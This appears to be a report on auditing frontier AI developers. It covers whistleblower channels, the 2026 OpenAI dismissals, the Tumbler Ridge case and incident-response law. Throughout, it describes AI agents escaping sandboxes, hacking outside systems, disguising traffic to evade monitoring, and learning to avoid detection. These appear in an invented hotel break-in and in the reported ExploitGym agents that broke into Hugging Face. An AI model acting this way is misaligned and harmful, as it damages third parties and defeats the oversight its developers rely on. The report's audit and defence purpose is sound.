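In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to have internal reporting channels. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The two laws differ in several ways that matter for an audit:

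| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for handling critical safety risks | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others |
| Which concerns count | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| Anonymous internal reports | Large developers must provide a process for them | Each country decides whether companies must accept them |
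| Reply | An update every month | Acknowledgement within seven days, then feedback within three months |
| Going to the press | Not among the protected disclosures | Protected in some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public |

The Directive protects more people than SB 53 does, but generally only when they report a breach of the law. SB 53 also covers reports of dangers that break no law, if they are large enough. The Directive works through each country's legislation, so it may be of little use to a researcher in San Francisco. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about large-scale risks from their models.

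Neither the California law nor the European one ensures a quick decision. In California, a company could send monthly updates for a year, each truthfully saying that the investigation continues. In Europe, a company could take a week to acknowledge a concern and three months to give feedback, by which time a frontier developer could be nearly ready to release its next major model. An auditor who checks only for legal compliance could therefore approve a pathway that is too slow to affect a release.

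### Following concerns from start to finish

The most direct test of a pathway is to follow real concerns through it. The auditor takes every serious concern from the past year and a random sample of the others, finds the first message about each, and works forward to the reply. The times might look like this at an invented company that promises a decision within ten days:

| Concern | First message to log | Log to triage | Triage to decision | Decision to reply |
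|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same day | 1 day | 6 days | 1 day |
| B | Same day | 2 days | 7 days | No reply |
| C | 19 days | 1 day | 3 days | 2 days |
| D | 1 day | 1 day | Open after 60 days | None yet |

If the company measures from when somebody logs a concern and counts only the concerns it has decided, its average is under seven days. The employee who raised Concern C waited 23 days, including the 19 days her manager kept the message before logging it, but the company would record four days, its fastest time. The average would also leave out Concern D, which nobody has decided. The auditor should therefore measure from the first message and list open concerns separately.

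Someone may close a concern before it is resolved, either because it duplicates another concern that is still open or because an engineer has promised to fix the problem the following month. The auditor should check that the fix exists. The auditor should also ask the person who raised the concern whether the log describes it fairly, because "agents running without monitoring" can easily become "improve monitoring coverage" by the time it reaches an executive.

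Interviews can reveal concerns that never entered the log. The auditor should choose whom to interview from a full list of staff and include junior and night-shift staff. This test is hardly possible if the company decides whom the auditor may meet, and thezvi reports that OpenAI limited which staff outside assessors could talk to under its agreements with them in November 2026.

People who have left a company can often speak more freely. *OpenAI firings* (Geo News, 2026) reports that when David Robinson quit OpenAI in September 2026, he published an article arguing that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Auditors should hear from such critics, but also from people who left for ordinary reasons, because people who resigned in anger may remember events selectively. It is useful to ask both groups whether they ever decided not to raise a concern.

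### Submitting a test concern

An auditor can also submit an invented concern and see what happens to it. Suppose the auditor reports anonymously, at 11 p.m. on a Friday, that a training run appears to have internet access it shouldn't have. A member of the board's risk committee knows about the test, and so does one person who can prevent staff from shutting down real work unnecessarily. The auditor then measures how long it takes for someone with the power to stop the run to see the report.

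The test can also check whether the channel is anonymous. A form described as anonymous may still require staff to log in with their company account, which would make them identifiable from the system's logs. The auditor can submit the concern from an ordinary employee's laptop and then ask the IT department to find out who sent it.

A second test concern might accuse a vice-president of hiding bad test results. This would show whether the system automatically sends him a copy, for example because he is on the mailing list for new reports. The auditor should tell him about the test soon afterwards and delete the accusation from his record. Frequent tests could also do harm, because staff may respond more slowly to a real report if they suspect it is a drill.

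### Exit and confidentiality agreements

Staff may stay silent because of an agreement they signed. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

The auditor should look for such terms in a sample of the agreements that people signed, including individual settlements, because the current template may be better than last year's. A clause that requires staff to tell the company before they speak to a regulator is plainly worrying. A very broad definition of confidential information can have a similar effect. If it covers everything an employee learned at work, she may reasonably believe that she can't tell anybody about a danger, even where the law says she can.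 A good agreement lists the authorities and internal channels to which staff may always take a safety concern.

### When the log is empty

A company may tell the auditor that nobody raised a serious concern all year. There may have been nothing to raise, or staff may have sorted out their concerns in informal conversations. They may also have been afraid to report anything, or not known how.

Suppose ten employees notice serious problems in a year, and each has a 20% chance of reporting what they saw. If they decide independently, the chance that the log of reported concerns stays empty is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each has only a 5% chance, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So an empty log at a company with several serious problems suggests that employees who notice problems rarely report them. In practice, people don't decide independently. If a company fires one person who spoke up, all ten may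 keep quiet, and the log could be empty even if most of them would have reported the problem a month earlier.

For each incident in the past year, the auditor can ask who had seen the problem coming and whom they told. If two engineers had warned about it in a chat channel and their warning isn't in the log, the escalation pathway missed a concern. An anonymous staff survey can also help, especially if it includes questions about whether people know how to raise a concern and whether they expect to suffer for it.

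A team that reports forty small problems a year may be safer than one that reports none. A company that rewards managers for having few recorded concerns will probably get few, whether or not its models are safe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company confirmed three dismissals on 1 October without giving names. Its initial statement alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't specify what information it accused them of mishandling, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

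The Wall Street Journal's fullest account appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the suspected leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

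Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

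Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had helped write a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets first.

Wang's case was different, because OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

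OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The leaders said the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but that they preferred to keep individual employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an OpenAI spokeswoman told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. She said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

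The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. The researchers had criticised OpenAI openly for weeks without apparent punishment. In September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, but a company might tolerate general criticism on social media and still resent someone who helps outside investigators find specific problems.

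The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect people whose phones are lost or stolen. But they also remove the best evidence of what somebody said, so if the chats were harmless, the researchers no longer have the messages that would prove it.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could get much further by establishing:

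- which written policy each researcher broke, and whether it was in force at the time
- what permission Korbak and Balesni had to talk to METR and Greenblatt, and by which channels
- how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened messages they shouldn't have, especially those who had never raised a safety concern
- whether anyone whose decisions the three had criticised took part in choosing to fire them

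The third of these is probably the most informative. If OpenAI fired everyone who did the same things, its explanation would be much more convincing. If it usually gave a warning, the auditor would want to know what made these three cases worse.

SB 53 may protect some of what the researchers did. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who might count as people with authority over him. He would still need reasonable cause to believe that the proposal disclosed a specific and substantial danger, and a proposal about future designs may look more like a disagreement about research policy. The law is less likely to cover his conversations with Greenblatt or Korbak's with METR, because neither Greenblatt nor METR is among the recipients it lists. An employee who helps an outside evaluator at the company's request could therefore have less legal protection than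 one who goes to the Attorney General.

The way OpenAI carried out the dismissals was a problem whatever its motives. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they aren't breaking it themselves, so their safest response is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. OpenAI may have had legal reasons not to publish the details, but it could have given each researcher a written explanation and told the remaining staff exactly which conduct it prohibits.

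In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers similarly asked the company to state clearly how, and within what limits, employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls clear and good rules on this a key early test. He also argues that OpenAI's stated support for open discussion proves little, since the company would have said the same in any case.

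Anthropic has published a clearer rule, which employees can check before they speak. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026, it said employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. However, Balesni and Korbak were worried about the architecture of future models. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry about a secret design couldn't describe it to METR without breaking the rule, so she would depend entirely on the company's internal pathway.

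Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI had fired two other researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner says that the accusation was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. An auditor should examine the files from both episodes, because a pattern would be easier to see across five dismissals than three, but shouldn't assume that the episodes have the same explanation.

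### The Tumbler Ridge decision

A concern can also be about a user. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a person in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the user appears to have killed two relatives at home and six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

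OpenAI said it didn't report the conversations because they didn't meet its criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company also weighs the user's privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. These concerns are serious, because many people write about violence when they are working on a novel or are angry for an evening, and an armed police visit can itself end badly.

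Some employees had urged OpenAI to notify the authorities. Lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

Several steps of the pathway seem to have worked. Software flagged the conversations, people read them, and the concern reached someone who could make a decision. It matters who that was, because a global affairs team manages a company's relations with governments and the public and so has reason to worry about how a report to the police would look. If the allegation is true, OpenAI gave the decision to people with a conflict of interest. If it is false, the company should be able to produce a dated record of who decided and why.

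An auditor would ask separately whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly and whether the threshold was any good. The shooting came almost eight months after the conversations, so staff could reasonably have concluded in June that an attack wasn't imminent. However, a threshold that requires an imminent attack excludes someone who is clearly dangerous but has no date in mind, and a company that bans such a person will probably see no further warning signs.

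Knowing about the shooting makes it hard to judge either question fairly. An auditor could reduce this problem by giving experienced threat assessors the files of fifty accounts that OpenAI flagged that summer, with the names and outcomes removed, and asking which they would have reported. If most of them picked this account and only a few others, OpenAI's decision would look poor even by the standards of the time. If they picked thirty accounts or disagreed with one another, the case would look much more difficult. The auditor should also ask whether the employees who wanted to call the police could appeal, and whether anyone told them why the company decided against it.

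SB 53 wouldn't have helped those employees much. The law took effect six months after their debate, and a danger from one armed person probably wouldn't meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. People who review users' accounts may not count as covered employees either. A company therefore needs a pathway for concerns about users that doesn't depend on the law's protections.

In September 2026, an American journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). If OpenAI's reviewers saw those messages in 2025, they had a failing safeguard to escalate as well as the risk the shooter posed. A failing safeguard needs its own incident report because it can affect many other users, and banning one account would not have fixed it.

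British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also alleges the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the shooting, despite public apologies from Sam Altman. An auditor could check this by listing each promised reform and asking who was responsible for it, when it took effect, and how reviewers have handled similar accounts since. The most telling evidence would be an account that OpenAI reported to the police under its new rules but would only have banned under the old ones.

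## Incident response procedures

Employees can only escalate the problems they notice in time. Once a model or safeguard has failed, somebody has to stop the failure, tell the people affected, and make sure it doesn't happen again.

An incident is an event in which a model or safeguard caused harm, or acted or failed outside permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody stopped it or by luck. Some events are both. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server and leaves without damaging anything, the event is an incident because the agent acted outside its limits, and also a near miss because only luck prevented harm. A company should record such an event as an incident and note that it did no harm.

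The number of incidents a company appears to have depends on how it defines "incident". Suppose in one year a firewall blocks 300 attempts by a company's agents to reach outside computers, agents get through eight times without doing damage, and one agent deletes a customer's files. The company had one incident if it counts only harmful events, nine if it also counts the eight harmless escapes, and 309 if it includes the blocked attempts.

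A board can't discuss 309 events individually, but the total is still useful. If blocked attempts rise from 300 to 900 after the company adopts a new model, that model may be attempting to escape more often than the old one did. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors investigate near misses in which the company detected and blocked an attack, to learn how the attacker behaved and how well the controls worked.

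### What the law counts

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an AI agent's hacking ability on Saturday 6 March 2027. The agent's task is to attack a practice server inside a sandbox, but an engineer has left a network route open by mistake. At 2:00 a.m. the agent finds the route, breaks into the booking system of a hotel in Lisbon, copies a list of guests and leaves, and nobody gets hurt.

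California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
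- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

The hotel break-in didn't involve the model's weights, and the theft of a guest list falls far short of a catastrophe. The company arguably lost control of the agent, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The company may still have to report the incident as deception if the agent disguised its traffic as a routine software update to avoid the company's monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because the company designed this evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. The company would still have to judge whether the disguise demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

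If the agent broke in without deception, the company probably doesn't have to report it in California. This gives companies an incentive not to look closely for deception, because a company that never does can honestly believe it has no duty to report. An auditor should ask who looked for deception and what they found.

SB 53's whistleblower rules define incidents slightly more broadly than its reporting rules do, and include stolen weights that lead only to property damage. An employee could therefore be legally protected for handling a type of incident that the company doesn't have to report.

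The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's reporting rules. The hotel break-in would therefore raise the same question about deception under the New York law.

The European rules are broader. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to report serious incidents from the entire lifecycle of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which should include tests before release. The listed incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. The company would have to judge whether a break-in at one hotel is serious. Its lawyers could also argue that the AI Act defines serious incidents by consequences such as death or serious harm to property, and that the Act's definitions override the Code's.

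Even if the company decides that the break-in wasn't serious, it may have to revise its Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The Code cites near misses as an example of events that can undermine this justification. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the revised report within five business days of approving it.

The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents even if they haven't signed the Code. A separate duty under Article 73 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025).

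A company's internal definition should be wider than any of these. If staff record only what the law requires them to report, the hotel break-in might never enter the company's incident register, and nobody would have to find out why the route was open.

### Deadlines and what starts the clock

The table gives the deadlines for a first report. The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the part of the RAISE Act that covers reporting.

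| Rules | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
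| New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
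| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer reads the first alert about the hotel at 9:15 on Monday 8 March and writes to a colleague that the agent has got into somebody's server and hidden its traffic. The response team confirms this on Friday 12 March. If the incident is reportable in New York, the company might count 72 hours from Friday and file on Monday 15 March. But the engineer probably had enough facts for a reasonable belief on 8 March, so the report would have been due on Thursday 11 March.

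California's law refers only to discovery, so a company can more easily argue that it discovered the incident when its investigation ended. The auditor should find the earliest message that describes the essential facts, count from its date, and ask the company to justify any later date.

The European reporting period starts when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. If a customer uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer may not learn this until months later. If the developer's own test goes wrong, the period starts as soon as someone understands the alert, because that person already knows which model was responsible.

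The reports also differ in how much they contain. California and New York ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The first report under the EU Code must also cover the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California and New York, amending the report is optional.

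The two states keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries, so an auditor can't check any of this from public sources. The auditor needs the company's copy of each report and proof of when it was sent. The auditor also needs the company's reasons for each decision not to report an incident.

### From the first alert to closure

Incident response begins with detection. In the hotel case, monitoring software sends an alert at 2:04 on Saturday, but nobody opens it until Monday. Monitoring also misses some incidents, so the Code requires signatories to check sources such as media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users and other outsiders report incidents, for example by telling them about any direct reporting channels. The hotel's manager may well notice the break-in before the company does, and she needs a way to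 report it.

The on-call engineer then rates the incident's severity, which determines whom to wake and how quickly they must act. The rating should reflect what could have happened as well as what did. Losing a guest list is a fairly small harm, but an agent that can get into a hotel's computers might have got into a hospital's. The rating should stay high until someone confirms that the agent has stopped. Anyone on the response team should be able to raise the rating, but lowering it should require a written reason from someone outside the team that ran the test.

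Containment means keeping the incident from getting worse. The main options are:

- stopping the run, which suits a test or a training run that has gone wrong
- limiting access, for example by cutting every agent off from the internet while customers keep using the model for conversation
- rolling back, which means returning to an earlier version of a model or its settings

In the hotel case, the engineer should stop the agent and close the network route for everyone. A rollback is more useful when a released model starts misbehaving after an update. It works only if the company has kept the earlier version and its safeguards ready to run.

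Staff must preserve evidence while they contain the incident. They should save the agent's instructions, actions and outputs, the network records, the sandbox's settings and the fingerprint of the model's weights. They should also keep their own messages, which show who knew what and when. Shutting down a machine can erase its memory, so the software should automatically copy the memory when it stops an agent. Nobody should leave a dangerous agent running just to collect more evidence.

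Much of the evidence may be gone before the response begins. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company deleted key data too soon, and its incident logs did not contain enough of the conversations for investigators to work out what happened. This makes a repeat more likely. The sample recommendation is to keep flagged sessions for a set period, such as 90 days.

That would help only with incidents that somebody flags. Suppose the monitoring misses the break-in, the company deletes unflagged logs after 30 days, and the hotel discovers the theft in October. The company could no longer tell whether its agent was responsible. The sample finding is rated medium risk, which seems low, since a company without logs can't show that any other part of its response worked.

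A company could keep the full logs of its own tests for at least a year, since the good privacy reasons for not keeping every customer's conversations for years hardly apply to them. For customers' agents, it could keep a smaller record of which outside systems they contacted. It should also suspend automatic deletion of related data as soon as somebody opens an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, reports that the European Commission considers it essential to start tracking relevant information before any incident occurs, because that information is so easily lost or overwritten.

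The company also has to notify the authorities and the victim, in this case the hotel. The reporting rules in the table cover only the authorities. Data protection law may require the company to tell the hotel, but the company's procedure should require it in any case. A useful warning includes when the agent got in, which weakness it used, what it copied and whether it left anything behind, so that the hotel can fix the weakness and warn its guests.

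Lawyers may want to delay such a warning in case it looks like a confession. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident to the authorities is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal cautions that this may not hold in practice. A company could reduce the delay by preparing a factual template in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate the wording while the hotel's system is still open to attack.

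An investigation into causes should go beyond the first mistake it finds or the person who made it. The network route that an engineer left open explains how the agent got out, but not why it attacked a hotel instead of the practice server it was told to attack, or why nobody read the alert for two days. The Code requires a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

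Each cause should then lead to a corrective action with an owner and a due date. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors check whether a company fixes a problem at the right level, which might mean retraining the model, changing its data or tightening access to its infrastructure. In the hotel case, the company might block outside connections by default, rewrite the agent's instructions and pay somebody to watch alerts at weekends.

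Someone who doesn't own any of the corrective actions should decide when to close the incident. That person should see evidence that each fix works, since a ticket marked "done" may only mean that an engineer wrote code. Closing an incident can also affect legal deadlines, because the Code makes the final report due 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company can therefore postpone the report indefinitely by keeping the incident open, though it must keep sending updates every four weeks.

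### When the intruder is the company's own model

In an ordinary cyberattack, the company is the victim and usually knows little about the attacker. In the hotel case, the attacker is an agent the company controls, and the company has a record of most of what it did, while the victim may know nothing. This makes some of the work easier. Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder before cutting off access, to find every account the intruder controls, but a company can usually stop its own agent immediately and study the logs afterwards.

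Unlike investigators of an ordinary attack, engineers can also rerun the attacker many times. They can run the same model with the same instructions in a sealed copy of the test, where the "internet" is a set of fake websites. If the agent attacks a fake website in 12 of 100 runs, the hotel break-in was not a fluke.

Locking out a human intruder and repairing the weakness usually ends the attack, but stopping one AI agent leaves the same model running in every other agent that uses it. Any of those agents might do the same thing if it found a way out, which makes containment harder. The response team therefore needs a list of everywhere the model runs, and everywhere that any newer model the company trained from it runs.

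The company's own tools may also be less trustworthy than usual. Some developers give their models access to internal messages and code, so the response team should coordinate through a channel that no model can read. Staff may want an AI model to help search millions of lines of logs, but the model under investigation shouldn't summarise the evidence. Whichever model they use, a person should check the original records of the most important actions.

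Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help explain an attack. But this reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, and it is less useful if people can't easily read it. The Code lists this loss of readability as an example of information that helps the AI Office judge whether safeguards work.

Retraining a model also carries a risk that repairing a server doesn't. If the company penalises the model for every break-in that the monitoring software catches, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to stop breaking in. Engineers should therefore test the retrained model in situations that appear unmonitored.

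The company is investigating itself. The people who trained the model often understand it best, and their findings could delay their own launch. They should take part in the investigation, but someone outside their team should lead it and decide what the company tells the hotel.

### Proposals for incident response

One argument for planning incident responses in advance is that prevention will sometimes fail. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. The paper also says that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because a model can show unexpected abilities after deployment. The theory doesn't predict how often severe AI accidents will happen, and people can reasonably doubt that they are inevitable, but a company needs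 a response plan even if they are only possible.

Several proposals try to make incident response a standing duty. METR (2025) includes sections on serious incident readiness, resources and risk culture in a safety framework document based on the EU Code. Gomez and colleagues include incident response in their sample audit plan because the remaining risk is high and nobody has tested the company's ability to respond. In their example, the audit should establish whether the company can contain and remedy confirmed misuse of a model for cyberattacks. An auditor who followed that example too closely would test the company's response to a malicious customer but not to incidents caused by its own AI agent.

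Regulators have mostly worked on reporting. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for serious incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields match the information the Code requires. Standard forms should make it easier to compare incidents across companies and notice when the same failure happens twice.

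The Code's incident rules require a company to describe its response and to provide resources that suit the severity of the incident, but they set no deadline for stopping a model. A company could take a week to stop an agent and still comply with the reporting rules, as long as it told the AI Office on time.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that a critical alert is false and its 35-second system for stopping a model address this gap more directly. Both are useful standards because an auditor can time them. They would be even more useful with a deadline for warning the victim, which could reasonably be 24 hours after the company identifies the victim.

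### Rebuilding the timeline

The people who write an incident report often took part in the response, and they may leave out delays without intending to mislead anyone. The auditor should build a separate timeline from the logs before reading the report, then compare the two. In the hotel case, the comparison might look like this:

| Event | Written report | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first leaves the sandbox | Saturday, 2:00 | Thursday, 23:10, without reaching the hotel |
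| Company detects the problem | Monday, 9:15 | Alert on Saturday at 2:04, opened on Monday at 9:15 |
| Company contains the problem | Monday, 9:20 | First agent stopped on Monday at 9:20; two others used the same route until 16:40 |
| Company warns the hotel | Friday 12 March | Email sent on Monday 15 March |

According to the written report, the company contained the incident five minutes after detecting it. But the logs show that the alert went unread for 55 hours, and that two other agents could still escape for more than seven hours after the first agent stopped. They also show an escape on Thursday that the investigation missed. If someone had noticed that escape, the problem at the hotel might not have happened.

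As with release records, the auditor should prefer logs that the team under examination can't edit. The best check is the hotel's own records, if it agrees to share them. If they show that the agent returned on Sunday but the company's logs don't, those logs are incomplete.

### Finding events that nobody recorded

The incident register lists only the events that someone at the company chose to record. To find the others, the auditor can review a year of monitoring alerts and customer support tickets and decide which ones describe real incidents. Alerts that staff closed within seconds as false alarms deserve particular attention, as do customer complaints that an AI agent did something strange.

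Suppose this review finds 30 real incidents in the alerts and 12 in the tickets, with 9 appearing in both. That makes 33 different incidents. If the register contains only 21 of them, staff failed to record at least 12.

The auditor can also estimate how many incidents neither source caught. The alerts caught 9 of the 12 incidents in the tickets, or 75%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the 30 they found are 75% of the total:

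total = (incidents in alerts × incidents in tickets) / incidents in both = (30 × 12) / 9 = 40

About seven more incidents may have left no trace in either source. The method, which ecologists also use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, assumes that an incident's chance of triggering an alert doesn't depend on whether a customer notices it. In practice, dramatic incidents are likely to trigger an alert and be noticed by customers, while quiet ones are likely to be missed by both, so the true total is probably higher than 40. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, but a board can still use it as a reason not to treat the register as complete.

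### Running an unannounced drill

A tabletop exercise can show whether staff know the plan, but the auditor needs a drill to find out whether an alert will wake anybody at 2:00 a.m. on a Saturday. The auditor could write a simple, harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent and contacts a server belonging to the auditor's own firm. As with a test concern, a few people should know in advance so that they can prevent real damage.

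The auditor then records how long it takes for an alert to appear, for someone to read it and for the program to stop. The auditor should also check whether staff saved the logs, gave the event a sensible severity rating and entered it in the register. Because the target is the auditor's firm, the auditor can see whether the company warns the firm and gives it enough information to act on.

The drill can also test how the company handles outside reports. A colleague of the auditor could call the support line and say that one of the company's agents seems to have broken into her server. If the support staff treat the call as a routine computer problem, they would probably treat a real victim's call the same way.

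One successful drill doesn't prove the company will respond well every time, especially if the most experienced engineer happened to be on call. The auditor should repeat the drill with a different team and disable something the plan relies on, such as the main messaging system.

### Checking that the fixes still work

Gomez and colleagues recommend checking whether incidents led to appropriate changes, such as model updates, stronger controls or revised policies. An auditor who checks soon after an incident may find everything in order because people are still paying attention. Six months later, the engineer who wrote the fix may have left, and the person who watched alerts at weekends may have moved to another job.

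The auditor should therefore choose some closed incidents from at least six months ago and try to reproduce each failure. In the hotel case, this means testing whether a harmless program can leave any current sandbox, including those set up after the incident, since engineers may have built them from an old template that still has the open route.

The auditor should also ask engineers to repeat the sealed test with the current model. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to verify that companies retest models after a fix, including under adversarial conditions where appropriate. If the original model attacked a fake website in 12 of 100 runs and the current one attacks in none, the fix has probably helped. But a model that still attacked in 3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without an attack. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tests a year could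 expect 300 attempted break-ins. As with the sampling of updates, engineers would need 299 runs without an attack to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and they would have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

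## The 2026 agent incidents as tests of incident response

The invented hotel break-in resembles several real incidents of 2026, in which AI agents left the tests they were meant to take and entered other organisations' computers. OpenAI has published enough about the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, for outsiders to reconstruct most of its timeline. An auditor with access to the original logs could also check whether the published times are right.

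### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model the company did not intend to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program using a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

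The sandbox didn't stop the agents from exchanging messages or reaching the internet, and they did both through an internal server that was there to supply them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

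The table gives the main intervals, using OpenAI's times in UTC.

| Interval | Start and end | Length | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early alert to the first intrusion at Hugging Face | 27 June to 11 July | 14 days | OpenAI's alert log and Hugging Face's server logs |
| First intrusion to the alert that started OpenAI's response | 11 July, 04:38, to 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | The same logs |
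| That alert to the first tests stopped | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | The alert log and the stop commands in the testing software |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its own role | 16 to 20 July | 4 days | The disclosure and the first message at OpenAI that makes the connection |
| OpenAI's discovery to its notice to Hugging Face | 20 July | Less than a day | The messages, as kept by both companies |
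| OpenAI's discovery to its public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 day | OpenAI's announcement |
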